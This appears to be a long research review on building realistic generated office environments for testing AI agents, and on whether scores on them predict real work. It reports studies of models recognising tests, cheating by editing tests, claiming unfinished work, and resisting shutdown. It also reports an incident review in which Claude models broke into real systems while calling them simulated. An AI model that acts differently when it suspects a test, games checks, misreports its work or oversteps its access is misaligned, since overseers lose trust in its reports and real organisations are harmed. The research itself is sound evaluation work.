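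Souly and colleagues separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. If a manager asks an agent to hide a loss from Harrow's board, the request looks like a test even if the files are good. A folder containing only the three files the agent needs also looks suspicious, but that is a fault in the environment, which the builder can fix.

They closely imitated the coding tool Claude Code and gave it ordinary tasks taken from their own staff's work. Even the best model could pick out the imitation only 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. With the sabotage tasks, models could still easily recognise the same imitation, and they often gave the high stakes as a reason.

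Kissane and colleagues met the same obstacle in a scenario where a model could prevent its own shutdown. The realism win rate stayed near zero when they supplied real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real material then raised it by only about four more points. Their judge was also suspicious of real conversations in which people had asked for something harmful. Some suspicion is therefore unavoidable in a test of serious misconduct, but the test can still be informative if the model would be equally suspicious of the same request at a real firm.

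Most of the evidence about the environment comes from coding tests. Kissane and colleagues recorded the reasons their judge gave when it correctly identified a test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), an update to the auditing tool, describes the details its developers changed after reading transcripts. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, searched 900 tests and found five in which the model seemed unsure whether the situation was real.

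| Cue | How Harrow's files could give it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exam-like request | The instructions end with "save your result as answer.txt". | GPT-5.2 relied largely on cues like this when classifying transcripts (Williams and colleagues). |
| Too little clutter | The folder has three spotless files and nothing else. | The judge often called tests "too clean", and did so much less once they used real material (Kissane and colleagues). |
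| Contradictory responses | Two searches give different customers for order HP-2071. | The same judge gave this as a reason. |
| Impossible task | The workbook the agent needs will not open. | Agents most often suspected a test of whether they would make up an answer (*OpenAI-HuggingFace*). |
| Fake-looking value | A delivery has the tracking number 123456789. | In one run, Kimi K3 thought an invented identifier looked like a "fake mocked value" (Lim and Neo). |
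| Convenient clue | The first email in the inbox reveals the fraud. | Anthropic made such clues subtler and moved them later, along with other changes. |
| Stock names | The largest customer is Acme. | Anthropic made names more specific and varied in the same set of changes. |
| Empty folders and impossible dates | "Contracts" is empty, and a reply predates its question. | Suspected only. |

Models have cited the first five cues when explaining their judgements, but these explanations may not be the real reasons. Anthropic's changes reduced awareness as a group, so it is unknown how much the names or the clues contributed. A builder could learn more by estimating the effect of each feature separately, as *Propensity Inference* (2026) does for features of its test environments, such as the richness of background material.

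Adding clutter to make files look less tidy can also introduce contradictions. When Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real code, the judge flagged tidiness less often but inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had to keep track of a more complicated environment while making up responses. A builder who adds 200 background files to Harrow's folder risks the same problem unless all the files come from the fact record.

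An agent could also identify invented files by their planned flaws. If Harrow's files are perfect except for one duplicated order, the agent may recognise the duplicate as a trap. Scattering harmless flaws through the other files should make the duplicate stand out less, though this too is only a reasonable guess.

### Raising realism, and what it did to behaviour

*Petri 2.0* added a second model that checks each of the auditor's actions and sends back any that seem implausible to be rewritten. Its developers also rewrote the scenarios by hand, adding background detail so that the auditor had less to invent. On Claude models, the two changes together cut stated awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. The checker alone cut it by 37.2%, and the new scenarios alone by 21.7%.

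Most models misbehaved about as often as before. Several took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, probably because they missed the opportunity, which now came later and among mundane material. In an office test, an agent that never opens the email about the fraud would look the same as one that reads it and behaves well. Before giving an agent credit, the tester should check the transcript to see whether it found the evidence.

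A model that mentions testing less often may still recognise a test. Ivanov, who developed a different set of alignment tests called LURE, reports that Petri's measures are good at reducing how often models say they are being tested, but do less to stop models from recognising the transcripts as tests when asked.

In their main experiment, Kissane and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 coding problems with a test that no honest solution could pass, and told it not to edit the tests. Using real prompts, tools and code raised the average realism win rate, the share of pairs in which a judge failed to identify the evaluation, from 4.6% to 32.8%, but did not significantly change how often the model cheated. This is mildly reassuring about the older results for that model. However, the judge still identified the evaluation in about two-thirds of pairs, so a model that behaves differently only when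 it is confident nobody is testing it might not have changed its behavior yet.

Ahlqvist and colleagues used copies of the model under test to make the test more realistic. Before each step, one copy criticised the auditor's draft and explained how to make it look more like real use. The auditor revised the draft, and another copy chose the most convincing version.

| Model | Realism win rate before | After | Concerning behaviour |
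|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | rose |

The revisions also changed what happened in the tests, so the results don't isolate the effect of awareness or establish that the three models had behaved well because they suspected a test. The original versions often showed GPT-5.5 clear wrongdoing, ordered it to stand down and left it nobody to consult, and it responded drastically, for example by emailing a regulator. The revised versions gave it a colleague to contact, and it raised its concerns with them instead. Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests in the original versions but went along with some harmful requests that were part of routine work in the revised ones. Opus 4.8 had longer tasks in the revised versions, which gave it more chances to claim work it had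 not done. The findings are still useful evidence of how the models behave in realistic offices.

The revisions also made the auditor drift from the behaviour it was supposed to test, especially with GPT-5.5, whose criticism took that behaviour into account only about 9% of the time. A builder who asks a model to make Harrow's emails more natural should then check that they still contain the evidence of fraud.

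Starting from real work gave the most convincing transcripts. Lim and Neo took 100 public coding sessions, cut each at a natural point and had an auditor continue it towards a situation such as a locked file. On a subset of 90 tests, the realism win rate was 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the real sessions they came from and 0.29 for tests the auditor built from scratch. Part of that realism came from real text, because the judge also saw the real opening of each session and the auditor added at most three exchanges. Still, the models voiced uncertainty in only 0.6% of the tests, and a scan of 100 unaltered sessions flagged one.

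Williams and colleagues compared their tests' predictions with how models behaved after release. They took conversations with an older model, removed the last reply and had the new model write another. GPT-5.2 classified these transcripts as tests only 5.1% of the time. Among types of misbehaviour whose frequency later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of change correctly in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, so the predicted rates need caution. Even so, a comparison with real behaviour is much stronger evidence of a test's value than any realism score.

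Conversations without tools are relatively easy to continue. For coding agents, the same team needed a model to simulate the response to every command. At first, a judge mistook these simulations for real sessions only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, almost an even split, when the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past responses and read-only copies of network services. The saved code serves much the same purpose as Harrow's fact record, since the simulator can look up details rather than invent them.

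An invented company has no real sessions to continue. A firm could instead start from its own employees' work and add invented files where the task requires them, but publishing the test would raise the confidentiality problem again.

### When a model takes a real system for a test

The opposite mistake, taking a real system for a simulated one, can do more damage. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

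Anthropic first accepted the models' claim that they had believed everything was simulated. That explanation became less convincing after a closer look at the most serious case, which involved Claude Mythos 5. Investigators showed each piece of evidence from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the preceding events. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by a clear conclusion that the system was real. The model also interpreted the reactions of real security companies as part of the exercise.

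The investigators also replayed the incident with altered evidence. At one point, the model said its target might be real in about 11% of replays, and adding signs of a real system raised this to 88%. The model acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time with or without these signs. An explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the harmful action the model had been planning, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

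So a model's stated belief may be partly a justification for what it is already doing. The model also admitted possible harm about twice as often when investigators described its answer as a private note (27% versus 13%). Both findings are reasons for caution about the split in the blackmail study, which relied on the model's stated beliefs.

An internal research model first decided that it was using a copy of the entire internet, then realised its mistake and stopped. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic later recreated the Mythos 5 case as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the recreation cannot show whether they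 would mistake a real system for a simulation.

Office tests pose a milder version of this risk because some invented file sets contain real companies' names and working email domains, such as the microsoft.com addresses in WINSYN's VS Code emails. An agent that has decided everyone in the files is fictional may see no harm in writing to them, so the test environment has to block outgoing messages.

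## What scores on generated files say about real work

A firm that wants an agent to prepare its quarterly reports might test two agents on Harrow's files. Suppose one scores 80% and the other 60%. The firm can conclude that the first would also do better on the firm's own files only if the gap is larger than chance would produce and the test ranks agents in the same order as their performance on real work. The agents must also get their scores by using the skill the test is meant to measure, not by exploiting quirks in the generated files.

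### Three models in four settings

Google's team ran three models on the 256 tasks in *SynthCorp*, three times each. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a small model that anyone can download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a much larger one, and Claude Opus 5.5 is a leading commercial model. The team varied what each model could consult (scores in per cent):

| What the model had | Gemma | DeepSeek | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
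| The schema only (a list of tables and columns) | 33.3 | 41.9 | 54.6 |
| The schema and one retrieved document | 42.3 | 56.2 | 71.2 |
| Search tools, used over many steps | 54.6 | 76.6 | 86.6 |
| Files and a command line, used over many steps | 47.1 | 77.7 | 88.8 |

The models rank in the expected order in every row, and the gaps are much larger than the statistical uncertainty. But these models differ so much in size and strength that almost any working test would separate them. Opus's lead over Gemma grows from 21 points with the schema alone to 42 with files. Its lead over DeepSeek shrinks slightly, from 13 points to 11, although *SynthCorp* says that Opus pulls further ahead of both when the models can work in many steps.

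The scores also depend on which tools the agent has. Gemma scored 7.5 points lower with files than with search tools, partly because it more often failed to answer. A score from the command line could mislead a firm that plans to give its agent a search tool.

Format matters even more for the comparison between the two stronger models. With files and a command line, more than half of Opus's failed attempts and 61% of DeepSeek's differed from the answer key only in format. If the grader accepts these answers, Opus scores 94% and DeepSeek 90%, so the gap between them falls from 11 points to 4. Gemma would still be far behind, because most of its failures were reasoning errors.

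### When agents are close together

Firms usually have to choose between agents of similar strength, which requires a more precise test. Gruenbaum and colleagues gave nine models the same 33 questions about one generated company, three times each. Accuracy ranged from 42.4% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. The difference was statistically significant for only three of the 36 pairs of models, all of which included GPT-5.4 Mini.

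The scores are very uncertain because there are so few questions. The 95% interval for Opus 4.8 runs from 61.6% to 90.9%, and halving its width would take roughly four times as many questions. Running the same questions again wouldn't help much. A new seed doesn't solve the problem either, because it produces a new company but reuses the same question templates.

Opus 4.8 also gave nine more correct answers out of 99 than the newer Claude Opus 5, a difference within the range of chance. Opus 5 had eight more runs that ended without a usable answer. Each run allowed at most 25 turns, 40 tool calls and 8,000 characters per tool response, so the score depends partly on how efficiently an agent searches. In real work, an employer could allow more calls.

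These limits may also explain why some of the hardest questions were so difficult. The nine models averaged 92.6% accuracy on simple filtering and 3.7% on questions that chain several steps. Every model had trouble computing the total length of all recorded calls. An agent that has to page through hundreds of call records 8,000 characters at a time could run out of tool calls before it finished, even if it understood the question.

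Sutradhar and colleagues compared two systems for searching WINSYN's emails, both using GPT-5.4. ReAct alternates between reasoning and searching. The other system, adapted from the open-source search platform Onyx, first splits the question into smaller ones. GPT-5.4 also scored the answers. ReAct had a higher weighted average score on all four email sets, ranging from 0.707 to 0.792, compared with 0.686 to 0.710 for the Onyx-based system.

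Whether ReAct or Onyx ranks higher depends on what the tester values. ReAct's answers covered more of the reference answer, while Onyx's contained less irrelevant material. Onyx scored higher on the Stripe emails when the judge gave each answer a single overall mark out of five. Both systems were less complete on long answers, such as project status reports, than on short ones.

The breakdown by answer length may be unreliable, though. Onyx's average relevance is above 0.70 on every email set but below 0.69 for both long and short answers, so these averages cannot all describe the same set of answers. Because both systems use the same model, the experiment also doesn't test whether WINSYN's questions separate strong models from weak ones.

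### Where people score on the same tasks

An agent's score is easier to interpret if people have attempted the same tasks. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026) has 388 tasks set in the workspaces of five kinds of worker, with 20,476 files of 74 types. Each task has its own dependency graph, and graders apply a total of 7,399 rubric items, about 19 per task. The best agent scored about 60% and the average agent 43.3%, while people working with tools scored 80.7%.

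The best agent scored about 21 points below people and 40 points below full marks. People also fell about 20 points short of full marks, and some of that shortfall may reflect very hard tasks or faulty rubric items. The results date from May 2026, so the best current agents may well have narrowed the gap.

A human score alone doesn't show that a test measures skill at work. The evidence is stronger if experienced staff score higher than beginners. Lu and colleagues found this kind of evidence in their valuation test, where more experienced people made workbooks with fewer structural faults. A builder could make the same comparison by testing a few dozen accountants on a generated company's files.

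### Shortcuts

Agents can also score well by using shortcuts, which are patterns left by the generator that let an agent find the answer without doing the intended work. The file sets already described contain several, such as file names that distinguish real documents from invented ones and memos that contain ready-made query conditions.

One way to look for shortcuts is to remove the material a task is supposed to require. *SynthCorp* does this in its schema-only setting, where the model gets no documents. It classes 205 of its 256 tasks as needing evidence from documents or the data catalogue. Yet Opus answered 54.6% of the tasks correctly from the schema alone, or about 140. Even if those included all 51 tasks that don't need such evidence, about 89 were tasks that were supposed to need it.

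A model may answer correctly without the files because a column name reveals the rule, because it guesses a common convention, or because the rule makes no difference to the answer in the generated data. How often this happens varies widely between companies. At the simulated music store, Opus scored 15.5% with the schema alone and 94.0% with the files, so success on those tasks clearly depends on finding and applying the documents. At the medium-sized coffee business, it scored 77.4% and 81.7%, so a high score there is weak evidence that an agent can find a rule in a memo.

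In *SynthDocBench*, Verma, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on a test of how well models read charts and text in long reports. A language model generated the 200 reports, which average 51 pages, and the models tested normally see only images of the pages. The team also gave GPT-4o the extracted text alone. On questions that combine several pieces of evidence, it scored 79.8% from the text and 36.0% from the images. From the images, the best model scored 78.9% in the standard set-up and 83.1% when each image held more pages. Those questions evidently don't require a model to read charts, although questions about a single chart do. On the single-chart questions, GPT-4o scored only 29.7% from the text and 45.7% from the images.

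Builders can also break up regularities while generating the files. Verma and colleagues worried that reports on a given subject would always have the same layout, which a model might learn to exploit. Their generator therefore chooses one of six layouts to suit the topic 60% of the time and picks one at random the other 40%.

Randomizing the layout in only some tasks weakens the link between topic and layout but doesn't remove it. Suppose Harrow's generator always plants its error on the board slide, so an agent can skip the checking and trust the workbook. If the builder leaves the error on the slide in 60% of tasks and picks one of the three files at random in the rest, the error lands in the workbook in about 13% of tasks. An agent that always trusts the workbook is still right 87% of the time. Picking the file at random in every task would reduce this to 67%.

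### Whether rankings carry over to real material

No published study appears to have ranked the same agents on both a generated file set and a real organisation's files. That comparison would be the most direct test of whether scores on generated files predict performance on real work.

The nearest evidence concerns single documents. Verma and colleagues compared their results with published scores on MMLongBench-Doc, a test that uses real documents, for the six models that had taken both:

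| Model | Generated reports | Real documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.5% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.6% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4o | 38.6% | 46.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 38.3% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.4% | 40.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.1% | 25.1% |

The rank correlation is 0.657, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The two tests rank the same model higher in 11 of the 15 possible pairs. Verma and colleagues take this as support for their test, but it is weak support because only six models were compared. If the two orders were unrelated, a correlation at least this high would still occur by chance about 9% of the time.

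Gemini leads by 14 points on the generated reports but comes third on the real documents. Verma and colleagues suggest that Gemini may be more familiar with the web-based charts that their generator draws. Its lead also depends on the number of pages in each image. Gemini scored 72.5% and GPT-4o 38.6% with five pages per image, but they scored 36.9% and 37.4% with one.

Two studies of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection and passes what it finds to a language model, compared generated and human questions about the same documents. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) found that search settings ranked in a fairly similar order on both kinds of question. The rankings of language models were less consistent, and that is the comparison that matters to someone choosing an agent. Systems also scored lower on the human questions.

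Kucia (2026) found in *Beyond Benchmark Scores* that real users' questions averaged 6.8 words and generated ones 15.7. The generator spread its questions evenly over 165 sources, while the real questions drew on only 53, mostly about a few administrative topics. Users also asked about things the generator never covered. Search systems that did well on the generated questions did substantially worse on the real ones, and tuning on the generated questions led to choosing a slower system.

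The same problem could arise even if Harrow's files were perfect. A test builder might ask for "the percentage growth in net sales between the second and third quarters of 2026", while a real manager would write "how did we do last quarter?" The longer question specifies which figure to use, so the agent doesn't have to work that out.

*SynthCorp* compares the data of Google's simulated bank and the real Czech one, and the design of the two tests, but not agents' scores on them. Google's team could have compared scores too, since BIRD already has human-written questions about the real bank.

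A firm could run such a study without releasing its files. It would give ten or more agents similar tasks on its own records and on those of a generated company of the same type, then publish only the scores. The two sets of tasks would need to match in difficulty and format, because otherwise differences in scores could come from the tasks rather than the files. OpenAI's comparison of predicted and actual misbehaviour after release, which concerns conduct, is closer to such a study than anything available for office work.

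### What gains from training show

There is also indirect evidence from training. If generated tasks resemble real work, practising on them should help an agent with tasks that the generator had no part in. Zhu and colleagues had a large model, GLM-5.2, carry out the 20,000 tasks they had generated around real documents. They then trained a model with 35 billion parameters to imitate its recorded steps, and ran three existing tests of professional work:

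| Test | Before training | After training | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents (tasks passed) | 13.4% | 25.2% | 29.7% |
| GDPval (Elo rating) | 1053 | 1352 | 1510 |
| JobBench (main score) | 15.0 | 25.2 | 33.8 |

Investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers created the tasks in APEX-Agents. GDPval covers economically valuable work from many occupations, and JobBench covers work that people would most like to delegate. Elo ratings come from comparing pairs of outputs, and under the usual formula, a 299-point lead means the trained model's work should beat the original model's about 85% of the time.

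The generated tasks may not explain all of these large gains. The smaller model was copying a much stronger one, GLM-5.2, and closed between about half and three-quarters of the gap between them on each test. It might have gained nearly as much by copying GLM-5.2's work on other tasks. The team also ran the agent with the same software, Stirrup, in training and testing, so the model may partly have learned to use Stirrup well. After training, it took 89 turns per JobBench task instead of 41, which suggests that persistence explains some of the improvement. To separate these effects, the team could have trained a second model on GLM-5.2's attempts at tasks from another source.

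In *Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation*, a Microsoft team turned lessons from 900 simulated computers into written advice for each occupation. They then gave the advice to an agent working on 100 new computers, without changing the model's weights. The agent's average score rose from 61.6% to 68.6%, and it did better on 83 of the 100 computers. Advice from only ten computers gave no improvement, while advice from 100 helped on 64 of the new computers.

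Some of this gain could come from learning patterns specific to the generator. A language model invents the colleagues, their demands and their errors, and similar patterns are likely to recur on the new computers. The team therefore also tested the advice on GDPval's 220 tasks, where the agent with the advice won 105 comparisons against the same agent without it and lost 67. The advantage is unlikely to be chance, though it was smaller for two other Claude models. So at least part of the advice is useful outside the simulation.

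However, GDPval doesn't test the main feature of the simulated computers. Its tasks average 1.2 reference files and take the agent about 17 minutes. The simulated projects have about 14 reference files, plus 112 other files on the computer, and involve more than eight hours of work. Better results on GDPval therefore don't show that an agent has become better at finding the right version of a figure among a hundred files.

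Even a clean training gain wouldn't establish that scores on the generated tasks predict performance at work. The gain comes from comparing an agent with an earlier version of itself, so it shows that the files contain something worth learning. A firm choosing between agents needs a test that ranks different agents correctly, which this comparison doesn't check.

Agents can learn useful habits from generated files even if a test on those files ranks the agents in the wrong order. Practising on Harrow's files could teach any agent to check whether "sales" means gross or net, a habit that would help at a real company. But if Harrow's tables are much tidier than real ones, an agent that handles tidy tables well and merged cells badly would score higher than an agent with the opposite strengths, although the second would be more useful in a real office.
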